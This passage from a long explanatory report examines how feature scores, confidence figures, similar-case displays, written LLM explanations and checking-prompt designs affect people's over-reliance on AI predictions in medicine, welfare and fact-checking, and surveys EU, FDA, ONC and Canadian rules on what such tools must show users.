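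The same problem complicates the job-centre results. If counsellors gave more help to people rated as likely to stay unemployed, some of them would have found work because of that help, and their ratings would then count as wrong.

### Feedback that comes late or never

An employment counsellor has to wait a year to learn whether someone became long-term unemployed, and the counsellors in the experiment received no feedback on their accuracy. A screener who sends an investigator may hear what the investigator found, but if she screens a family out, she will never learn of unreported harm to the child. Without feedback, users can't learn which feature scores to distrust or when a confident prediction tends to be wrong.

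The agency's own checks are slow as well. If a model predicts removal within two years, its local accuracy figure can't include children reported in the past two years, and similar cases with complete outcomes are at least that old. In Grimon and Mills' trial, screeners began using a model in November 2020 that had been trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. Policies, services and families may have changed by then. An agency could get earlier warning of problems by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of screened-out reports after a few months, although they would often have to work from the same incomplete records.

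## Several aids at once and written explanations

Sibyl gave child-welfare screeners several aids in one tool. A hospital could do the same for the invented patient, with feature scores, similar cases and a confidence score on one screen. The aids seem to suit each other, because the doctor can use a low confidence score to spot a doubtful prediction and then check the feature scores behind it, which she couldn't do with either alone.

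### Adding one aid at a time

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, tested whether combining such aids increases their benefit. They had 112 people judge whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the model's confidence score, the third also saw error rates for each kind of prediction, and the fourth saw all of this plus SHAP scores.

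All three groups with a confidence score did significantly better than the model, and the group with only the prediction did not. Nothing beyond the confidence score raised accuracy further. (The two groups with the most help were already better at the task before they saw any of it, so they had less room to improve.)

Participants learned about the model from the SHAP scores. When asked which feature had mattered most for a particular person, 64.3% of the fourth group answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other three. But this group was no better at detecting the model's errors. When participants and the model were both confident, participants' accuracy fell slightly after they saw the model's help, and this fall was significant only in the group with SHAP scores.

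The error rates may have misled people. Papantonis and Belle showed recall, which for high earners is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies, but they discuss it as if it were the share of "high earner" predictions that are right. The two shares can differ. The invented hospital's model warned about 300 of the 400 past patients who deteriorated, a recall of 75%, but only 68% of its warnings were right.

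In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined an AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy with one of four types of explanation to help 288 participants decide on loan applications. High confidence made participants follow the AI more. Feature scores did not improve participants' accuracy more than the other forms of help did. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, mainly by making participants follow correct predictions, but participants found them harder to understand.

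### When aids repeat one another and when they conflict

Some aids shown together come from the same calculation, so they are not separate evidence. A doctor might see "72% risk", "72% confident" and two long SHAP bars for the invented patient. For a yes-or-no prediction, the risk figure determines the confidence score. The SHAP scores add up to the 52 points between 20% and 72%, so if the 72% is too high, their total is too. The hospital's calibration check put the risk nearer 55%, which leaves only 35 points to explain.

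Similar patients can add new information, because their outcomes don't come from the model. They add less if the model's own neural network selected them, since it may have made the same mistake about all of them.

Now suppose the aids conflict. The screen shows the uncorrected 72%, medically plausible feature scores and a local accuracy of only 60%. The feature scores would look the same if the prediction were wrong, so the doctor shouldn't count them alongside the 72% as two aids supporting the prediction against one that doesn't. The local accuracy is evidence about whether the model is right, but it comes from only ten patients. Eight of them got the same warning and four of those deteriorated, a rate of 50% with a 95% interval from about 22% to 78%.

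The calibration check is more precise because it used 200 patients, so 55% is the best starting point. The doctor can then use the feature scores to see which measurements to examine. If she knows that a seizure may explain the raised lactate, she can discount that part of the prediction. The model's average prediction for this breathing rate was 35% when lactate was unknown, which shows how much of the warning depended on the blood test.

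Users may not weigh the aids this way. In Papantonis and Belle's second group, participants trusted high-confidence predictions more than low-confidence ones. This difference disappeared in the group that also saw the error rates, but returned in the group that saw SHAP scores as well. The researchers suggest that reasonable-looking explanations and high confidence together outweighed the poor error rates. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on trust ratings from groups of about 28 people, but the same thing could happen with the invented patient.

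### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Instead of placing a confidence score beside feature scores, software can calculate which features make the model uncertain. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, do this with a network that compresses each patient's record before making a prediction. A second network tries to rebuild the record from the compressed version. It learned from the training patients, so it should rebuild similar records well and unfamiliar ones badly. The uncertainty is

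Σ over features i of wᵢ × |xᵢ − rᵢ|

where xᵢ is the patient's value for a feature, rᵢ is the rebuilt value, and wᵢ is the feature's share of importance in the prediction. Suppose the invented patient's lactate has a weight of 0.55 and a rebuilding error of 0.2, while breathing rate has a weight of 0.45 and an error of 1.0. The total is 0.11 + 0.45 = 0.56, mostly from breathing rate, so the doctor might count the patient's breaths again.

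Wang and colleagues describe a man whom a model wrongly flagged for lung cancer. His total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker". An oncologist concluded that the model needed to know how much he smoked. This is sensible, but the calculation measured only how badly the network rebuilt the entry, so it could not show that a yes-or-no answer was too crude. The method is also better suited to detecting unfamiliar patients than noise. If the hospital had treated a thousand patients with the same readings and half had deteriorated, the network might rebuild the next such record almost perfectly and give it a low uncertainty score.

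Five medical experts tested the method on nine images of blood cells. When they saw only an uncertainty score, they agreed with the model's wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Seeing the explanation of the uncertainty then tended to raise their confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts, apparently taking agreement about what made the case difficult as evidence that the prediction was right.

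*Getting a CLUE* (2020) presents an earlier method, which compares a case the model is uncertain about with a similar one it would be certain about. In the paper's user study, machine learning practitioners predicted whether a model would be uncertain about a new case. Those who saw simpler, linear explanations of the uncertainty did worse than random guessing.

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022), 71% of evaluators preferred to have the uncertainty explained as well as the prediction. But in a larger experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), explaining the uncertainty did not significantly change how often people used the AI's answers. The 208 participants checked eight factual claims with an AI that was right about half of them. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed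 more research. Everyone saw a certainty figure and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also read why the AI was uncertain, and another read reasons for its verdict.

| | Certainty figure only | Reasons for the uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 71% | 76% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 32% | 39% |
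| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 55% | 57% |

The differences in the first two rows were not significant, but the difference in the third was. Both kinds of written explanation led people to open fewer of the documents that could have shown the AI was wrong.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes the method that produced the explanations. Software finds passages in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict, and a language model then describes how they affect its certainty. Some participants found these explanations confusing. The certainty figure was also easy to misread. In one example, the AI judged a claim false with "31% certainty". With two possible verdicts, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so the 31% must have been on a different scale. A participant who read it as the probability that the verdict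 was right would have concluded that the claim was probably true.

### Why users skip the check

Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing. Suppose the doctor spends five minutes carefully examining each prediction and catches half of the model's errors. For the 2,000 past patients, she would spend 10,000 minutes to catch 120 of the 240 errors, or about 83 minutes per error caught. People understandably look for a shortcut. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that users seldom analyse each explanation and instead form a general view of when to follow the AI. The mere presence of an explanation can then make the AI seem competent.

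The two aids could complement each other if the doctor used the confidence score to choose cases and the feature scores to help decide what to examine. If she checked only the 240 predictions with confidence below 80%, she would spend 1,200 minutes and catch 55 of their 110 errors, or about 22 minutes for each one caught. However, she would not check the 130 wrong predictions with higher confidence.

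Fluent explanations can also make checking an AI's answer seem unnecessary. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, reports a study in which 27 students solved visual puzzles first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy fell from 49.8% to 48.8%. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) cites research in which even explanations with no useful content made people overconfident.

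Users' own judgement matters at least as much as what the screen shows. In Cohen and colleagues' study, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This protects people who are confident and right, but it also means the most confident mistakes are the hardest to correct. When a user agrees with a model, the user has no reason to look further. The neurosurgeons who could choose whether to see a heatmap wanted it more often when they disagreed with the model, so they were least likely to take a second look at a mistake they shared with it.

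### Designs that prompt checking

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think before accepting advice. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis is meant to interrupt a snap judgement. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another.

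Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once, with or without a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The others used one of three designs that prompt checking. They decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. These are the results for meals on which the AI was wrong:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Designs that prompt checking |
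|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong decision | | 30% | 26% |

The fall from 64% to 48% was significant, but the fall from 30% to 26% was not. People with no AI still did much better on these meals than people with any kind of help. The three designs did not differ significantly, and adding a confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference.

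Across all the meals, participants got 33% of decisions right with the new designs and 35% when they saw the advice immediately. The figures imply that the new designs, which led to better decisions when the advice was wrong, led to slightly worse ones when it was right. Participants also found the new designs more complex. People tended to like and trust the most effective designs least, which is a problem for a hospital whose doctors can ignore the tool.

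Buçinca and colleagues also report that the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't. When the AI's advice was wrong, the first group's share of right decisions rose from 2% to 11%, while the second group's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient. Cau and Spano later found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of people, although they didn't test designs that prompt checking.

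Later evidence suggests that these designs help only in part. All the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' experiment decided on their own before they saw the model's prediction, and they still accepted 53% of its wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment on language models by Bo and colleagues, in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other interventions could reduce over-reliance but slowed decisions.

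Showing advice only on request has a further drawback on a ward, because a doctor who is sure that a patient is stable has no reason to ask for the prediction and would miss the warning when she needs it most. A 30-second wait might be acceptable for a treatment plan, but probably not for an alarm.

### Evidence for and against the doctor's own idea

Miller argues that the recommendation itself is part of the problem, because people focus on it and only decide whether to accept it. He compares current tools to a friend called Bluster, who always announces an answer and defends it. He would prefer tools that act like Prudence, a friend who asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it. He calls this approach evaluative AI. It follows an account of reasoning in which a person notices something unexpected, thinks of possible causes and looks for evidence that makes each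 more or less likely.

The invented patient's doctor might suggest the seizure as the cause of the raised lactate. The tool would list the timing of the seizure as evidence for this and signs of infection as evidence against it. The doctor could then ask about sepsis and get the evidence on that. The display would be about the patient's illness, whereas a SHAP chart is about the model's calculation.

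Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the user has time. The neurosurgeons became more accurate when they saw the model's predictions, and a tool without predictions would lose that benefit. It would also do little to help a doctor who never thought of the right diagnosis, unless it also suggested possibilities.

Some evidence is encouraging. One of the two studies with positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review gave clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI displays with 25 intensive-care physicians, and some of the displays come close to Miller's idea. A physician could select a treatment plan for a patient with sepsis and see how common the plan was and what had happened to similar patients who received it. Each physician thought aloud through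 four difficult cases, three of them with an AI display.

Conflicting information sometimes prompted the checking that designers hope for. One display flagged a patient's history of heart-valve disease as unusual, but according to her notes, a recent scan had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who had no AI for this patient gave more than a litre. A list of the patient's typical features had no visible influence on anyone.

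Displays could also make physicians doubt their own plans. One physician wanted to give a patient diuretics, which remove fluid, and then noticed that "pretty much nobody did that". A rare plan is not necessarily a bad one, and the study could not show which decisions were better for the patients.

The outcomes of past patients may also be poor evidence for or against a plan. For two of the patients, the displays favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure, and many physicians disagreed. The displays probably did so because doctors give these treatments to the sickest patients, who more often die despite them. This problem affects feedback on a doctor's own plan as much as it affects a recommendation.

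### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a table of feature scores into a paragraph, or give reasons for their own answers. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which general users found stories based on SHAP scores more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. The stories greatly improved users' understanding of the model but did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

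Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with probabilities in two further experiments. In one, 100 students worked on difficult visual puzzles. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six of ten items.

| | Puzzles, written explanation | Puzzles, probabilities | LSAT, written explanation | LSAT, probabilities |
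|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students shown probabilities recovered from wrong predictions more than twice as often as those shown written explanations, but the difference across the four groups with AI help was not significant (p = 0.055). The answers also came from different models, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the written explanations and a specialised network for the probabilities, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

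On the LSAT questions, students who read ChatGPT-5's written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for those shown its probabilities, 48.5% for those shown the AI's answer alone and 55.5% for those who read explanations by human experts. They were the only group to beat the model's 60%. Their advantage in accuracy was significant, but the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery from wrong predictions, so one of the two may be a mistake.

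Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. An LSAT question also contains all the information needed to check an explanation, so a student can compare each step with the text. A doctor often can't do this, because the fact that would refute the explanation may be missing from the patient's record.

Marusich and colleagues found no such benefit with 320 online participants, who predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. The participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them.

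None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and the effect of the persuasive explanation fell just short of significance. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, and it slowed decisions. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which explains why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not improve the results.

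A written explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's actual process). A language model could write that the invented patient's lactate and breathing "together suggest sepsis" even if the 72% came mostly from the patient's age. SHAP scores, despite their many faults, do come from running the prediction model.

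### Citations and self-stated confidence

Like similar cases, the sources a language model cites give the user something outside the model to inspect. The doctor has to check that the source exists, that it supports the statement and that it applies to her patient. The judge missed the first kind of error, signing an order that relied on fictitious cases.

Even genuine citations usually don't show how often the model was right on similar questions, which is the most useful part of a similar-case display. The model may also cite only documents that support its answer, so the user won't see the ones that contradict it. Example X-rays that all show the AI's diagnosis have the same fault.

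Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time, so most of the benefit can't have come from reading them. The researchers had also chosen sources with correct information, which a real system can't guarantee. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, two documents opened beside each claim, and 64% of participants read both every time. Making sources easy to open seems to encourage people to read them, although these participants had been asked to evaluate the AI and had little else to do.

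A person who opens a document may still not know whether it is reliable. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of quality. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less, so the people who most need to check the AI may be the least likely to do so.

A language model can state its own confidence, the counterpart of a confidence score, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am 90% certain". Warren and colleagues cite evidence that phrases like the first can reduce over-reliance, but this helps only if the model expresses doubt in the right cases. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would have reassured students when they needed a warning. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people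 tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations.

A hospital can check the calibration of stated confidence as it would for any other score. But it would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the model or its instructions, since either change could affect how often the model writes "90%".

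## What the law requires users to be shown

Few rules require developers to display feature scores, similar cases or a confidence score. Most require something more general, such as the means to interpret an output, and let the developer choose how to provide it. As of December 2026, the main European rules do not apply yet, and the most detailed American ones are due to end on 28 December.

### The EU's duties towards users

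The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use as sensitive. Examples include public authorities' decisions on essential benefits and courts' research into facts and law. A system can also be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, and these products include many medical devices. The invented patient's model would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

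Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions to the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they must describe what the system can do to explain its output and give information that helps people interpret it.

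A provider must therefore always state the system's accuracy, but the Act doesn't require feature scores for every system. For the invented model, a warning that predicted risks are far too high for patients with chronic lung disease would help a doctor much more than the overall figure of 88%. Article 13 arguably requires such a warning if the provider knows of the problem.

These instructions go to the hospital, and the doctor may never see them. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

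The easiest response to the duty on automation bias is a warning on the screen or in a training course that, like the written cautions in *Loomis*, would be the same for every case. The duty on anomalies comes closer to requiring a case-level warning. If a nurse typed a lactate of 42 instead of 4.2, a flag beside the prediction would help the doctor notice the error. But the Act doesn't specify a flag, and it leaves the provider to decide whether to use confidence scores, prediction sets or abstention.

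### The new timetable

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The EU then postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A benefits caseworker would therefore get the Act's protections eight months before a doctor who uses a medical device.

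One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. No official standard yet specifies what a display must contain for a user to "interpret" a prediction.

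The amendment left the Act's basic approach in place. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only delay the problem, because the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems. But those requirements barely cover what appears on the screen, so a provider has a lot of freedom to decide what users see.

### Explanations for the person affected

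Article 86 gives a separate right to the person affected by a decision. Suppose a benefits agency refuses a claim partly because of a model's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the claimant believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation. The agency must then explain the model's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

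This explanation comes after the decision, whereas the caseworker needs help beforehand. It also has to cover the agency's whole decision. If the caseworker ignored the model and refused the claim because of a missing document, a list of the model's top features would not explain the refusal. A counterfactual such as "with an income below €1,400, you would have qualified" might help the claimant, but the caseworker couldn't use it to check whether the recorded income was right.

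The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers most uses in Annex III but not systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product. The invented patient would therefore probably not have this right for the doctor's decision, although other laws on medical care or data protection might provide a similar one.

The starting date of this right is less clear than the others. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A claimant who asked for an explanation in December 2026 could easily face an argument about whether the right had any effect yet.

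### When American software escapes device review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals such as a heart trace, or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result.
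- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Under the fourth condition, a developer that provides an explanation may avoid device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the condition. This guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

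No explanation would exempt the invented patient's model from FDA's device requirements, because the model predicts deterioration within the next 24 hours. FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for that software, but it would if the software predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

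In another example, even closer to the invented ward, software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration is a device, partly because repeated readings count as a pattern. Software that analyses X-rays is also a device, whether or not it displays a heatmap.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical", so developers have to judge where the limit lies for less urgent decisions. The revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but in Covington's view this didn't change the overall approach.

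### What counts as the basis of a recommendation

For software that could qualify, FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The account should describe the data and the results of validation studies, so that professionals can judge whether the results apply to their patients. The software should also identify its inputs and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values in the patient's record. To avoid overloading users, it should show the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available.

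In one example from the guidance, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written report and not the image. The labelling gives the product's purpose, intended users and a summary of its performance. But the software is still a device because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about the datasets, and doesn't show the key variables behind each recommendation.

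Feature scores could supply the key variables, but not the other information FDA wants users to have. The guidance doesn't mention SHAP or any other method. A chart can show that breast density raised a score by 12 points without showing whether the developers tested the algorithm on women like this patient. FDA also wants users to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching her details to the criteria in a clinical guideline. A doctor can look up a guideline and disagree with it, but a bar chart of features doesn't let her do the same with a neural network's calculation.

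One example that does meet the condition uses similar cases. Software tracks how many steps a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day, compares the patient's average with that of people of similar age, background and disease severity, and suggests follow-up options. It also reports limitations such as days with missing data, which is a case-level uncertainty cue. But the example doesn't include what happened to the people in the comparison group or how often the software's suggestions suited them, so the doctor still wouldn't know the software's local accuracy.

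None of the recommendations calls for a confidence score or a prediction set. FDA asks for the "knowns/unknowns" about a patient, and a developer could meet this by reporting a missing blood test. Even if the invented patient's record were complete, the 72% could still be 17 points too high.

### The model card and its repeal

Another set of American rules concerns electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies record software. The programme is voluntary, but Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* cites the department's figures that certified software supports the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

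The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to provide information about the predictive tools they supplied with it, and to manage the tools' risks. ONC called this information a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 items, known as source attributes, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performs.

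The rule required that users be able to get a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out" by 31 December 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A doctor could therefore see the 72% with only a link to the model card. She could learn from the card which features the model used, but not which ones had raised this prediction.

ONC is now removing both the model card and the risk-management duty through another rule, HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still drops the model card. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December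 as the date for the model card, so the duty formally remains in force until then.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. The office also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and for a federal anti-discrimination rule. At the proposal stage, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

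Most people who commented on the proposal opposed dropping the model card, and some argued that its real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is a good reply to the point about clinicians, because a purchasing team can use the card to reject a tool that nobody tested on older patients, even if no doctor reads the card. The team can also compare the developer's accuracy figure with the hospital's own results.

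A developer that wants the FDA exemption still has a reason to describe its data and validation, because the fourth condition calls for much of the same information. Nonalgorithmic therefore slightly overstates the change when it writes that this record will now exist only where a hospital demands it in a contract. But the two sets of rules don't cover the same tools, and a hospital can no longer count on a standard list to compare across products.

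### What Canada requires for officials

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. Departments first assess a system's possible impact and place it at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person has to make the final decision.

The official mainly receives documentation and training. From the second level up, the department must provide documents on the system's design and functions. The third level adds training courses, and the fourth requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them. The official should learn enough to review, explain and oversee the system.

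The requirements are more specific about what the person affected must be told. At the higher levels, the department must give anyone it refuses a benefit or service a meaningful explanation with the decision. Since a 2023 revision, the explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the principal factors behind the decision. An official needs to know the reasons for the output to write this explanation, so the official may be shown something like feature scores as an indirect result of the duty to the claimant.

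If the software drafts the list of factors only after the official has refused the claim, the official can't use it as a check before deciding. The directive doesn't require each output to come with a figure for how often the system is right about similar claimants.

Canada and the EU both distinguish between explaining a decision to the claimant and preparing the official to use the system. The EU is more specific about performance, since Article 13 requires accuracy figures in the instructions, while Canada is more specific about training, which it ties to the impact of the decision. The Canadian directive doesn't bind provincial agencies, which run most child-protection services.

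### The rules and the three aids

Feature scores fit these rules best, because regulators often ask for reasons or the means to interpret an output. Similar cases are optional everywhere. Uncertainty mostly appears as an overall performance figure:

| | Reasons for this prediction | Similar cases | Performance figure | Case-level warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from 2027 and 2028)** | Means to interpret the output, form open | Optional | Required in the instructions | Users must be able to notice anomalies, form open |
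| **FDA guidance, for exempt software** | Key variables and how the logic applied to the patient | One possible comparison | Validation results | Missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs |
| **US model card (until 28 December 2026)** | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| **Canada's directive** | Principal factors, for the person affected | Not required | No figure required beside the output | Not required |

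Unlike the other rows, the FDA row describes what a developer should provide to keep software outside device regulation. A developer whose software is a device has to satisfy other requirements, which this guidance doesn't cover.

In the invented example, the doctor's screen could meet most of the requirements in the table by showing the 88% accuracy figure, two SHAP bars and a link to the validation study. She would still not see the 55% from the calibration check or the local accuracy of 60%, and none of these rules clearly requires the screen to show either figure.

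### Should the law require explanations?

One argument for requiring disclosure is that users can't find out some facts for themselves. A doctor can't tell from a prediction which data the developers used, and a judge can't reconstruct a secret formula. Developers also have little commercial reason to advertise that their model does badly on certain patients. When the US government introduced the model card, it said it wanted clinical users to have a "consistent, baseline set of information", as Healthcare Finance News reported. With a common baseline, hospitals also don't each have to negotiate for the same facts.

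Requiring reasons for individual predictions can also be worthwhile. They sometimes reveal serious faults, such as a model that relies on a patient's ID number. An official who has to justify a refusal also needs more than a score. Explanations could help a claimant appeal even if they did not improve accuracy.

A developer could satisfy the rule with a display that doesn't improve decisions. Regulators can easily check whether the screen lists the key variables, but it is much harder to check whether doctors who see the list reject more wrong recommendations. Experiments such as the one with deliberately biased models give little reason to assume that they do. FDA says that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, but a test of whether doctors understand the screen could still miss over-reliance.

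The exemption makes this problem worse. If the developer of the mammogram software added the missing information, including a clear chart of key variables, the software might escape device regulation even though its recommendations would be no more accurate. If the chart also made doctors more confident in wrong recommendations, the need for regulation would be greater than before, but the software might no longer be subject to it.

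A better rule would probably require developers of the riskiest tools to provide evidence about users' decisions. They could have doctors judge the same kinds of cases with and without the display, including cases where the model is wrong, and report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. This testing would cost more than adding a chart, and small developers would find it especially hard to afford. Tests with volunteers also might not predict behaviour on a busy ward.

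Hospitals and agencies could also record what users do after deployment. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording overridden alerts and reversed outputs, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These figures don't show which decisions were right, and an AI that passes a request to a reviewer hasn't necessarily recommended refusing it. But the agency can use the figures to decide where to start checking, which it couldn't do with a list of features on each reviewer's screen.
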